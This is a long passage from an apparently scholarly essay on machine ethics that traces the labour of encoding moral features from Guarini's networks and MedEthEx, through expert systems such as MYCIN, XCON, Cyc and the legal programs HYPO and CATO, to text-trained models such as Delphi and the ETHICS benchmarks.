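Guarini himself concluded in 2006 that non-trivial classification might be possible, but that reclassification is more problematic. People reclassify a case when they change their verdict after comparing it with another. For example, Judith Thomson asked readers in 1971 to imagine that kidnappers had connected them to a violinist who would die without the use of their kidneys for nine months. Some readers who thought they could disconnect themselves then changed their minds about abortion after rape, because they could find no difference that justified opposite verdicts. The network cannot reclassify cases this way by itself, because it cannot represent or communicate its reasons.

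Guarini's later work counts against Dancy's use of neural networks. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) raises doubts about whether they support Dancy's kind of particularism. In 2013, Guarini examined how the trained network represented a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden imposed on her, avoiding nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to, but its internal representation of the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini takes this to mean that Jill's reasons still carried some weight, though the killing outweighed them.

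Guarini interprets the network using contributory standards, which specify the direction in which a feature counts. On the weaker version he adopts, a feature's weight can vary from case to case, but its direction stays the same. MedEthEx's learner can handle changes in weight, provided that strengthening one reason never weakens another so much that the verdict flips. But the network provides little evidence that morality works this way, because Guarini chose the phrases, and most people would expect those in his sample cases, such as revenge and saving innocent lives, to keep the same direction. A better test of Dancy's claim would include features that count for an act in some cases and against it in others.

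### Deciding whether a feature applies

Particularism concerns which way a feature counts once people agree that it is present, whereas open texture can make it unclear whether the feature is present at all. Developers must define a feature or list examples of it before cases arrive, and eventually a case comes up that neither the definition nor the examples settle. Someone must then make a moral judgement about whether the term applies, so even a carefully written manual cannot make encoding purely clerical work.

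Lanzarone and Gobbo take an example from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being. If "injury" includes psychological injury, a care robot that tells a patient about a bad scan may be breaking the law. They argue that rules alone cannot determine whether a term like "injury" applies to a situation, so a program also needs precedents. Like SIROCCO, their proposed system would interpret a rule through its past applications. It would also use concept hierarchies and rules with exceptions to extend the precedents to new facts.

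They provisionally conclude that no finite set of axioms can capture computer ethics, and that it is therefore uncomputable in general, though a program could compute part of it. But the lack of a finite set of axioms does not imply uncomputability. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication needs infinitely many axioms, yet a computer can decide whether any given statement in it is true. Open texture is a problem even without uncomputability, because the next hard case may need a decision that nobody has made yet.

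### Finding out which features are present

Even with a complete list of clearly defined features, a system would still have to detect them. A duty-based rule needs scores for harm or autonomy as input, but a robot receives camera images and sounds. Inferring the scores from these can take a great deal of knowledge about people. If no program contains that knowledge, a person must supply the scores, and the rule cannot work unsupervised.

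Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that the main implemented systems either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or relied on "some oracle" to supply the information in a suitable form. Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, for example, built an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's attack. They assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, and their test scenarios supplied the relevant information at the start. ETHAN, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built, chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft, but each plan comes labelled with the ethical principles it would violate.

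Some systems did gather their own evidence. A later governor monitors conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, using cues such as raised voices. At the Bristol Robotics Lab, Winfield and colleagues built robots that simulate the results of their possible actions, so a robot can predict that a person is walking into danger and move to intercept them. This works for physical safety, but Dennis and Fisher point out that simulating moving bodies cannot establish a risk to someone's autonomy, and that privacy within a family would also be hard to simulate.

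A robot would sometimes have to ask a person for the information it needs. Dennis and Fisher imagine a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot should check that he knows the risks and, if he does, let him smoke without bothering him. It needs to find out what he knows and how strongly he wants to smoke, and someone has to judge how much knowledge is enough.

Dennis and Fisher also found no settled account of what makes a suitable feature. The Andersons' robot uses both "readiness", which is mainly about battery charge, and the far more abstract "good". ETHAN treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate features, though both concern safety. Dennis and Fisher propose giving each feature its own evidence-gathering component, which would report to a central program that makes the decision. Developers could then add or improve one component at a time, but Dennis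 and Fisher acknowledge that the design does not solve any of the challenges they describe. Without an agreed moral framework, they think feature-based reasoning can at best choose the right outcome most of the time.

### Narrow domains and open ones

Even if particularism is true, a fixed list of features should rarely fail in a narrow domain. On a hospital ward, most of the conditions that could change whether a feature counts for or against an action stay the same from one patient to the next. Relieving pain, for example, counts in favour of a treatment for almost every patient. Dancy can accept this, since he denies only that moral judgement depends on such regularities. A fixed list should fail much more often in a general household robot, which would have to deal with surprise parties, practical jokes and promises made under pressure, where hiding the truth or breaking one's word may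 not count against an action in the usual way.

Open texture produces borderline cases in every domain, but the people responsible for a narrow domain can settle many of them by making a rule. A hospital can decide that missing one vitamin pill does not count as harm. The line may be slightly arbitrary, but staff can follow it and change it later. In an open domain, new kinds of borderline case would keep coming up before anyone had ruled on them.

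Even in the narrowest domain, gathering evidence is a problem if nobody supplies the features. Telling whether a patient is refusing freely is as hard for a robot programmed with three duties as for one programmed with thirty. MedEthEx avoids this problem because a doctor supplies the features.

Collisions also occur in narrow domains, as the two patients show, but developers there have a fair chance of finding the important ones. They could ask experienced doctors which facts would change their minds about a refusal, and infectiousness would probably come up quickly. Nobody could list the relevant facts for every situation where someone might need moral advice.

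Adding features to prevent collisions makes errors more likely for a robot that must gather its own evidence, because it has to detect each feature. Suppose it judges each feature correctly nine times out of ten and its mistakes are independent. It will judge all three of MedEthEx's duties correctly 73 per cent of the time, but all seven of Ross's only 48 per cent of the time. Some of these mistakes would not affect the verdict. Still, a developer who keeps the list short to reduce errors may leave out the feature that identifies the infectious patient.

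## What happened to expert systems and legal case-based reasoners

The ethical prototypes had few users and little funding, so it is hard to tell from them alone whether more labour would have made them larger. Expert systems are a better test, because they used similar methods and companies paid for some of them. Programs that reason about court cases are an even closer comparison. Kevin Ashley, who worked on Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, had earlier built one of the best known of these programs.

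### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

Historians usually trace the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" to the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. His *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) presented case studies of knowledge engineering, the work of turning an expert's knowledge into facts and rules that a program can use. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, by the Stanford team behind the medical program MYCIN, Feigenbaum also coined the term "knowledge engineering", adapting Donald Michie's "epistemological engineering".

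Knowledge engineers alternated between interviewing experts and testing the program. Suppose a doctor says that a long headache suggests tuberculous meningitis. The engineer asks how long the headache must last, how strongly it suggests the disease and what would rule the disease out, and then writes a rule. When the program lists tuberculous meningitis as a possible diagnosis for a man with migraine, the doctor explains that she meant only patients who already show signs of meningitis. The engineer rewrites the rule and they try another case.

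*Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's closing review, describes knowledge acquisition as the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. It divides the process into choosing the concepts, writing the rules, and refining them once the program has run. The team found that experts criticised rules much more easily when looking at a specific case than in the abstract. GenEth relies on this too when it shows an ethicist two cases that contradict each other.

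The team tried to do without the engineer, mostly without success. Experts could use editing tools in very simple domains, but they seemed to have less time to spend on a domain as it became more complex. The team also considered having a program read simplified transcriptions of journal articles, but decided that transcribing an article would take as much thought as writing the rules directly. MoralDM's developers later took on similar work when they simplified their dilemmas by hand.

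The team also had no tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts. Its best solution was to appoint a knowledge base "czar", one person responsible for keeping the rules consistent. The Andersons' projects were similar in that one ethicist decided the scores.

By the mid-1980s, a whole industry faced these problems. In 1986 a workshop on knowledge acquisition, planned for about 40 specialists, received some 120 papers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrasted unrealistic expectations with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

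### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN advised doctors on which organisms might be causing an infection and which drugs to give. By the late 1970s it had roughly 500 rules, each with a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. The scale was continuous, but the experts needed only four or five degrees, about as many as on the Andersons' scale from -2 to +2.

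A certainty factor also combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it. The team would have preferred to separate the two, but the experts were unwilling or unable to supply both numbers. MedEthEx's single score for each duty is a similar compromise, but the compromise was less risky for MYCIN. Its developers deliberately gave it overlapping rules, so that several lines of reasoning might lead to the same conclusion even if one was wrong. MedEthEx has no such redundancy, so one changed score can reverse its advice.

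*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules selected the patients, and the team ran the unmodified program on written summaries of their cases. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions, MYCIN's, and the treatment each patient had received. The specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

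| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

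The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. But the result is strong evidence that hand-written rules could match specialists in one narrow domain.

MYCIN also shows that an expert system can be useful even when experts disagree about its answers. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Four outside ethicists agreed with GenEth 85 per cent of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the ethicists chose between two actions while MYCIN's evaluators judged whole prescriptions, but the GenEth figure gives no reason to think that ethics has unusually little consensus.

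Medicine had a second check, because laboratories eventually identified the pathogen in each case. A laboratory result can show that a treatment missed the infection, but it can't settle which treatment was best, because someone still has to judge whether the doctor prescribed too much. The doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable pathogen, but they often achieved this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

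### Why doctors never used it

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. Liability probably wasn't the reason, because MYCIN never got far enough for a hospital to test the legal question. Yu and colleagues did list legal implications among the open questions, along with cost and acceptance by doctors. The team also knew that legal guidelines discouraged doctors from prescribing drugs without understanding why, which was one reason it made the program explain its advice.

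*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team's own account, gives more mundane reasons. Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Doctors also couldn't volunteer an important fact and had to wait for the program to ask about it.

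Knowledge acquisition also played some part. MYCIN needed more rules about other infections just as two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and it was hard to get funding to improve a program that already seemed large and competent. But the team thought it could have tested the existing version in a clinic with little extra work, and it held back mainly because it expected doctors to reject the program.

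After the team stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, its rules went out of date within five years because a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, changed how doctors treated several common infections. This was a failure of maintenance, and it would have happened even if the original rules had been easy to write.

For its next program, ONCOCIN, the team chose a domain that avoided several of these problems. ONCOCIN helped doctors manage chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. Written protocols described these plans in detail, so the engineers had a structured source to start from. Doctors already had to fill in a flow sheet for each patient, and ONCOCIN put that form on a screen. Entering a patient's data took five to seven minutes and replaced filling in the form by hand. Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981.

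### XCON and the cost of keeping up

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and customers' orders often left something out. After failing to solve the problem with a conventional program, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program, first called R1 and later XCON, checked each order, added or substituted parts, and drew diagrams of how they fitted together. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that a typical system had about 90 components and that DEC's manufacturing organisation had used the program regularly since January 1980.

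XCON handled far more cases than any ethical prototype. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and an estimated saving of $25 million a year. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 configurations would have been faulty. DEC could presumably tolerate these errors because a missing cable is noticed when someone tries to assemble the computer, and is cheap to replace.

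*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, an average of about 12 per working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change because a new rule can alter when many older ones apply. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

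If the $25 million estimate is roughly right, XCON saved about $4,000 a year per rule, which would pay for a lot of rewriting. DEC's engineers sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, much as ethicists disagree about cases. The engineers had a practical reason to settle the question, and settling it also improved the computers DEC delivered.

XCON is therefore strong evidence that people can write and maintain thousands of rules if the results are worth the expense. But XCON did not face the other half of the bottleneck, the labour of encoding each new case. A purchase order lists parts in terms the manufacturer has already defined, so nobody had to interpret a story before XCON could run. The customer and sales staff had already done most of the encoding in the course of business.

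### Cyc and the attempt to cure brittleness

Expert systems with good rules could still make absurd mistakes. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) recounts that a computer program in the 1980s diagnosed Douglas Lenat's Chevrolet with measles. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered into MYCIN that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it. Its developers had given it many rules about infections but had not anticipated such an entry.

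Lenat thought that programs made such mistakes because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to supply it by hand. His team entered facts such as that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Books rarely state such things because readers already know them, so Lenat did not expect a program to find them there.

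Moral stories also leave out much that their writers assume readers know. Truth-Teller's encoder, for example, had to add the client's right to know about a lawyer's inexperience. MoralDM, the ethical program that did the most to reduce its own encoding, took much of its vocabulary from a research version of Cyc, a large knowledge base that other people had spent years encoding.

In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By the time he died in 2023, he and his collaborators had spent more than 2,000 person-years on it and written more than 25 million rules, according to PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*. The labour was close to his higher estimate, but the number of rules was about 50 times his higher estimate. Some of this difference may come from how people count rules. Still, the team averaged about 50 rules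 per person per working day, so Cyc's supporters were not disappointed because rules were entered too slowly.

Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn mostly by reading, but people were still adding knowledge by hand decades later. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) covers Cyc's late commercial launch through a company called Lucid. In the article, Lenat defends some hand-coding, arguing that excelling at chess or Go is very different from holding conversations that lead people to decisions about human life.

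Critics regard Cyc as the most expensive demonstration that hand-coding cannot produce general intelligence. Marcus is much more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, and credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Outsiders have had few published tests for judging how far Cyc reduced brittleness. Decades of hand entry probably produced a resource that other projects could use, but not the general common sense that Lenat wanted.

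Cyc is a less encouraging precedent for ethics than XCON. XCON needed information about one company's products, whereas a program that handles moral problems in general might need much of the knowledge Cyc was supposed to contain, plus the moral judgments.

### HYPO, CATO and trade secrets

Lawyers argue from precedent, so they already had a use for programs that compare cases. In the 1980s Ashley built HYPO, which generates arguments about trade secret disputes. In these disputes, a company claims that someone wrongly took valuable information it had tried to keep secret.

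HYPO represented a dispute along 13 dimensions, each a kind of fact that can strengthen or weaken one side's position. For example, a company's claim gets weaker as it tells more outsiders about its secret. The program had about 30 cases. For a new dispute, it found precedents for each side, pointed out how the opponent could distinguish them, and suggested hypothetical variations by moving a case along a dimension. Ethicists later complained that Truth-Teller had nothing like these variations.

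CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed in the 1990s to teach law students, used simpler units called factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, and the person encoding a case records only whether it is present. CATO had 26 factors and about 150 cases.

Suppose a company keeps the formula for a glue in a safe and makes its chemists sign confidentiality agreements, but shows the formula to a possible buyer. A chemist leaves for a rival, which soon sells the same glue. Someone encoding the case would record two factors favoring the company, its security measures and the agreements, and one favoring the rival, the disclosure to an outsider. If another company had won a case with the same three factors, the glue maker could cite it. The rival might reply that the employee in the earlier case had also taken documents, which gave the court an extra reason to rule against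 his new employer.

Factors have some of the same weaknesses as duty scores. CATO cannot record whether the company showed its formula to one buyer or to fifty, and it treats each factor as always favouring the same side, though anyone persuaded by Dancy's particularism would expect exceptions. But lawyers can cite statutes and precedents to defend the direction they give a factor, and HYPO and CATO generate arguments for both sides without using a single rule meant to cover every combination of factors. With 26 factors there are about 67 million combinations, far more than 150 cases could cover.

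These case bases are small. CATO could have drawn on far more than 150 published American trade secret decisions, each with an official result, but somebody had to read every opinion and decide which factors it contained. CATO's small case base is therefore better evidence that encoding was a bottleneck than anything in the ethical prototypes' records. It isn't conclusive, because CATO was a research project and a teaching tool, and its students may not have needed a thousand cases.

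### Replacing the person who assigns the factors

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley then tried to automate the reading. In *Progress in Textual Case-Based Reasoning* (2006), they used two programs to predict the outcomes of legal cases from text. SMILE assigned factors based on a short description of the facts, and IBP (issue-based prediction) used those factors to predict which side would win.

IBP divides a trade secret claim into the issues a court must resolve, such as whether the information counted as a secret and whether the defendant obtained it improperly. It assigns each factor to the issues it affects. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, IBP predicts that side will win it. If the factors conflict, IBP checks the outcomes of similar past cases. It then combines the results for each issue into a prediction for the whole claim.

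SMILE had to recognise the same factor in very different sentences. "Smith showed Jones the recipe" and "Brown gave Green the blueprints" share almost no words, but both may describe a company disclosing its secret to the defendant. Replacing the names with the parties' roles and analysing how the words in a sentence related to each other made this easier. But people had to supply examples of the factors before SMILE could learn to find them.

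When people assigned the factors, IBP predicted the winner correctly in about nine cases out of ten. SMILE, the automatic encoder, was much worse at its task than IBP was at prediction, and the two together predicted outcomes with only some success. Since the reasoning program was the same, most of the lost accuracy came from replacing the human encoder. This comparison is the closest the older literature comes to a direct test of the encoding bottleneck. An automatic encoder could be connected to an existing case-based program, but the text classifiers of the 2000s were not good enough to replace a legally trained reader.

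SMILE had to judge 26 factors in each case, which gave it many chances to miss the one that mattered. This was so even though it worked from a short summary of the relevant facts, which was easier than a client's own story because a person had already left out most of what happened. For simple and routine decisions, later researchers learned to predict outcomes directly from the texts of earlier decisions, without hand-made factors.

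### What carries over to ethics

MYCIN and MedEthEx both advised on treatment in hospitals, but only MYCIN's developers could check their system against laboratory results, such as the identity of the bacterium in a patient's spinal fluid. No test can determine whether a doctor should have tried again to change a patient's mind about treatment. If the patient later thanks the doctor for persisting, that is some evidence, but he might have been equally glad if she had respected his refusal. This makes the lack of benchmarks in machine ethics harder to fix than if it were just a matter of effort.

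A program that predicts legal outcomes can be checked against what the court decided, whether or not the decision was just. Courts also have to decide the difficult cases that reach them, so legal case bases can include the disputes that the Andersons' method leaves out. Among ethics systems, SIROCCO came closest to having these advantages because the engineers' board also ruled on disputed conduct and published its reasons, but most moral problems never reach any board.

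Courts also do some of the encoder's work. Before a judge writes an opinion after a trial, each side has had a reason to find facts that help its case, and the court has decided which account to believe. A nurse dealing with a worried family has no record of facts gathered and settled in this way.

The MYCIN team recommended expert systems for problems with a fixed list of possible answers, a single set of data, and a vocabulary that was broad enough for the problem but still manageable. The treatment refusals that MedEthEx handles meet these conditions, but moral dilemmas in general do not, because nobody can say in advance what vocabulary they will need.

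XCON is strong evidence that encoding alone did not stop the ethical systems. With enough money, DEC's staff could rewrite thousands of rules a year, while MedEthEx had only a four-line rule. A hospital had little reason to pay for more encoding, because MedEthEx's answers to all 18 possible cases would fit on a printed card and nobody had shown that following them would save money or improve care.

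But XCON received orders that were already close to the form it needed, and ONCOCIN took over a form that doctors had to complete anyway. MYCIN required extra work from doctors, and its developers gave up on clinical use despite its excellent advice. An ethical adviser would be more like MYCIN. Its user would have to enter judgments about a patient's understanding, fears and family pressures, which, unlike MYCIN's laboratory results, would not already be stored on another computer.

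## What learning moral judgement from text changed

SMILE, the automatic encoder for legal cases, still looked for factors that people had defined in advance. From about 2020, researchers in machine ethics stopped defining factors. They took a language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of ordinary writing, and trained it further on moral situations described in English and labelled with people's verdicts. The model learned to predict the verdict from the description, without being given a list of duties or reasons.

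### ETHICS

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented ETHICS, a data set of more than 130,000 examples in five areas. Most were written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, who had passed a qualification test. The workers often wrote sets of examples that differ by only a few words, so that a model could not succeed just by spotting tell-tale words. In one set, someone is asked to walk a dog. They can reasonably refuse because the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not because the neighbours don't walk theirs.

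The team also took about 11,000 longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. It kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement.

| Area | Approximate size | What the model predicts | Ordinary test | Hard test | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 27,000 | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 59.9% | 38.2% | 6.3% |
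| Duties | 25,000 | Whether an excuse or a supposed responsibility is reasonable | 64.1% | 37.2% | 6.3% |
| Virtues | 40,000 | Whether a character trait fits a scenario | 64.1% | 37.8% | 8.2% |
| Well-being | 23,000 pairs | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | 81.9% | 67.4% | 50% |
| Commonsense morality | 21,000 | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way | 85.1% | 59.0% | 50% |

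The scores are for ALBERT-xxlarge, the model with the best average. In the top three rows, a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a related set correctly, so the scores understate its accuracy on single examples. If a set contains four examples and errors are independent, a score of 60 per cent corresponds to about 88 per cent accuracy on single examples. The average fell from 71.0 to 47.9 per cent on the hard test, which uses examples filtered to reduce superficial cues. This kind of filter favours examples that models find difficult, so some drop was inevitable, but the size of the drop suggests that the models had relied partly on those cues.

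The well-being task resembles what Jeremy's users did when they estimated how pleasant an action would be. Here the network makes the estimate, and nobody has to put a number on anything. Workers ranked pairs of scenarios, and the training procedure adjusted the network's utility function *U* to reduce

loss = -log σ(*U*(*s*₁) - *U*(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>-*x*</sup>)

and *s*₁ is the scenario that people found more pleasant. If the network rates *s*₁ three points higher, the loss is about 0.05. If it rates *s*₁ three points lower, the loss is about 3.05.

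The resulting numbers were often sensible but sometimes absurd. One model scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty cup at -1.7. It also scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,000, and everyone on Earth dying higher than a severe car accident. The cup example is the reverse of a collision, because the model gave different scores to two descriptions of the same thing.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left moral dilemmas out of the main data. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the team discarded any with low agreement. The team assumed that each text contained everything relevant, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. This assumption is Holton's "that's it" clause applied to a story instead of a list of duties.

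The team separately collected about 1,000 contentious cases to test whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish them from clear ones. Three models scored between 56 and 69 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Like MedEthEx, they would usually have answered a contentious case without any useful warning.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used far more data. They compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations, and used it to train Delphi, a model with about 11 billion parameters. Delphi outputs yes or no, or a short verdict such as "it's rude". It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The Andersons' programs would have needed features for the child's safety and pleasure to distinguish these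 cases.

Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen in training. GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model without this training, scored 60.2 per cent, which suggests that in 2021 training on web text alone was not enough for accurate moral judgement. But the test examples came from the same collection as Delphi's training examples, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would judge questions of a different kind.

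Jiang and colleagues put Delphi on a website, where the public sent it more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's answers rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* gives a milder example, in which Delphi's answers rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable.

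*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the project, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the team acknowledges that Delphi struggles with actions that may be unlawful. For instance, being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An emergency might excuse it, so a flat rule against running red lights would not fix the model.

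### Where the labour went

| | MedEthEx and GenEth | Models trained on ETHICS, and Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Duty scores that a person assigns | Sentences |
| Source of the verdicts | Ethicists | Crowd workers and forum voters |
| Training data | 4 and 17 cases | More than 100,000 examples, and 1.7 million judgements |
| Result of training | A rule that fits on a page | Millions or billions of network weights |
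| New kind of case | New duties, scales and questions | More sentences, or sometimes no change |

With systems that learned from text, researchers no longer had to list features, define a scale or rescore old cases when a new consideration came up. A text about a man with a contagious lung infection can mention the risk to others, so the model at least receives a fact that MedEthEx had no feature for. Researchers could also reuse one another's material. The Norm Bank, for example, pooled judgements from several sources.

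Learning from text did not reduce the total human work. At half a minute each, the Norm Bank's judgements would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person. But the work needed no knowledge of logic or moral theory, so thousands of people could share it. Hand-coding was slow because only a few people could do it.

The people who wrote the scenarios took over some of the encoder's decisions about which facts to include. A writer who describes a case as "I took the cash from a wallet lying on the street" has decided that the wallet is relevant and the weather is not. If the writer leaves out that the narrator then handed the cash to the police, the model cannot take it into account. As with hand-coded features, the model cannot distinguish two situations that are described identically.

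Researchers also had to decide whose judgements to collect. ETHICS drew on English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested Indian annotators on the commonsense examples, 93.9 per cent of their answers matched the labels, but the team had already removed the cases that divided its own workers. Moving to another culture still took a great deal of labour. For *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart containing about 78,000 examples, researchers again had workers write the sentences.

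The main loss was that people could no longer inspect the rule. Anyone can find the gap in GenEth's driving rule by working through it on paper, but nobody could have found Delphi's answer about a $15 billion Christmas by reading its weights. It was discovered only because a visitor happened to ask.

The assumption built into MedEthEx's learner is disputed, but it would also have ruled out preferring $100,000 to $101,000. A network trained on text has no such safeguard unless someone builds one in.

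### Whether predicting judgements is enough

Talat and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Delphi's correct predictions do not show that it learned ethics. They describe its training as fitting a probability *p*(*j* | *s*), the chance that an annotator would give judgement *j* about situation *s*. A perfectly trained model would reproduce the spread of answers from a poll of the same population, and they see no reason to expect it to do more than mimic that population.

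The model can still do more than repeat stored answers, since it can predict a poll on a question that nobody has asked before. The objection is to treating its predictions as a moral authority. If 80 per cent of a population think it is fine to read a teenager's diary, an ideal model will predict that majority view, which may still be wrong.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, put the objection in terms of the gap between "is" and "ought". Facts about what people do or believe entail nothing about what anyone should do unless combined with a moral premise. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist and misogynistic remarks. Choosing better people to learn from doesn't solve the problem, because the choice needs a standard, and learning that standard from the data it is supposed to judge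 would be circular.

They apply the argument to ethicists too, citing research in which professional philosophers' intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. So the Andersons' programs face the same objection as Delphi. Ethicists usually have reasons for their verdicts, and a crowd worker's label records no reasons, but MedEthEx did not learn from the ethicists' reasons either.

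Kim and colleagues propose that people supply principles justified by moral theory and written in formal logic. The principles turn each planned action into a factual question that a learning system can help answer. Suppose a delivery robot plans to jump a queue to save time. Applying one principle means checking whether the plan would still save time if everyone with the same reason jumped the queue. The answer depends on how queues work, so observation can settle it. Because the principles come from moral theory, the moral conclusions don't rest on opinion polls. But the proposal brings back part of the hand-coding, since somebody has to write the principles and the robot's plans in logic, and describing the plan as "jumping a queue" already takes some judgement.

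Jiang and colleagues largely accept the distinction between describing and prescribing. They present Delphi as a descriptive model of people's moral judgements. They compare it with a procedure the philosopher John Rawls outlined in 1951, which starts from the considered judgements of many people. Rawls later allowed a theory of justice to overrule a widely held belief, and common sense to force changes to the theory. Delphi covers only the part that starts from people's judgements, and the team calls it a first step.

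Delphi's developers also argue that leaving out moral training is not neutral. Computer systems already screen job applications and drive cars, and a model that has learned only from web text picks up the web's prejudices. This is a good reason to teach models something about people's moral views, but a weaker defence of Delphi's format, because Delphi's answer is "it's wrong" rather than "most of our annotators would object". Other researchers have used Delphi to steer software agents in text games, where its predictions work as norms regardless of what its developers call them.

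### Tests with the features already picked out

Later language models needed no special moral data set to answer moral questions, and many papers now test how well they do it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 such papers published between 2020 and 2025. The number of such papers had been doubling roughly every 14 months.

| What the tests did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
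| Asked for a verdict | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared answers with a reference standard | 52 |
| Asked for a justification | 33 |
| Examined how models weigh the relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether models notice that they need more information | 3 |

Snoswell and colleagues' main complaint is that in nearly all the cases, someone has already picked out the morally relevant features for the model. A test question might read, "Your friend stole medicine for his sick daughter. Should you report him?" The writer has selected a theft, an illness and a friendship, removed almost everything else, and used the word "stole" to label the act as wrong. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the model's work and grading the last 1 per cent. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models something closer to a raw stream of events, using text adventure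 games.

The missing ability, which they call moral sensitivity, is telling which facts of a situation matter morally. The people who encoded stories for Truth-Teller needed it to supply reasons that a story left unstated. Even the 23 papers on weighing features mostly tested models on features that someone had already picked out. A good score on such a test, like good advice from MedEthEx after a doctor has answered its questions, therefore relies on a person having supplied the relevant features.

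The survey's criticism of reference answers is less convincing. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so researchers should ask whether a model's verdict is reasonable and well justified instead of whether it matches a reference answer. But someone still has to decide which verdicts are reasonable, and two panels might well disagree.

### Adding irrelevant detail

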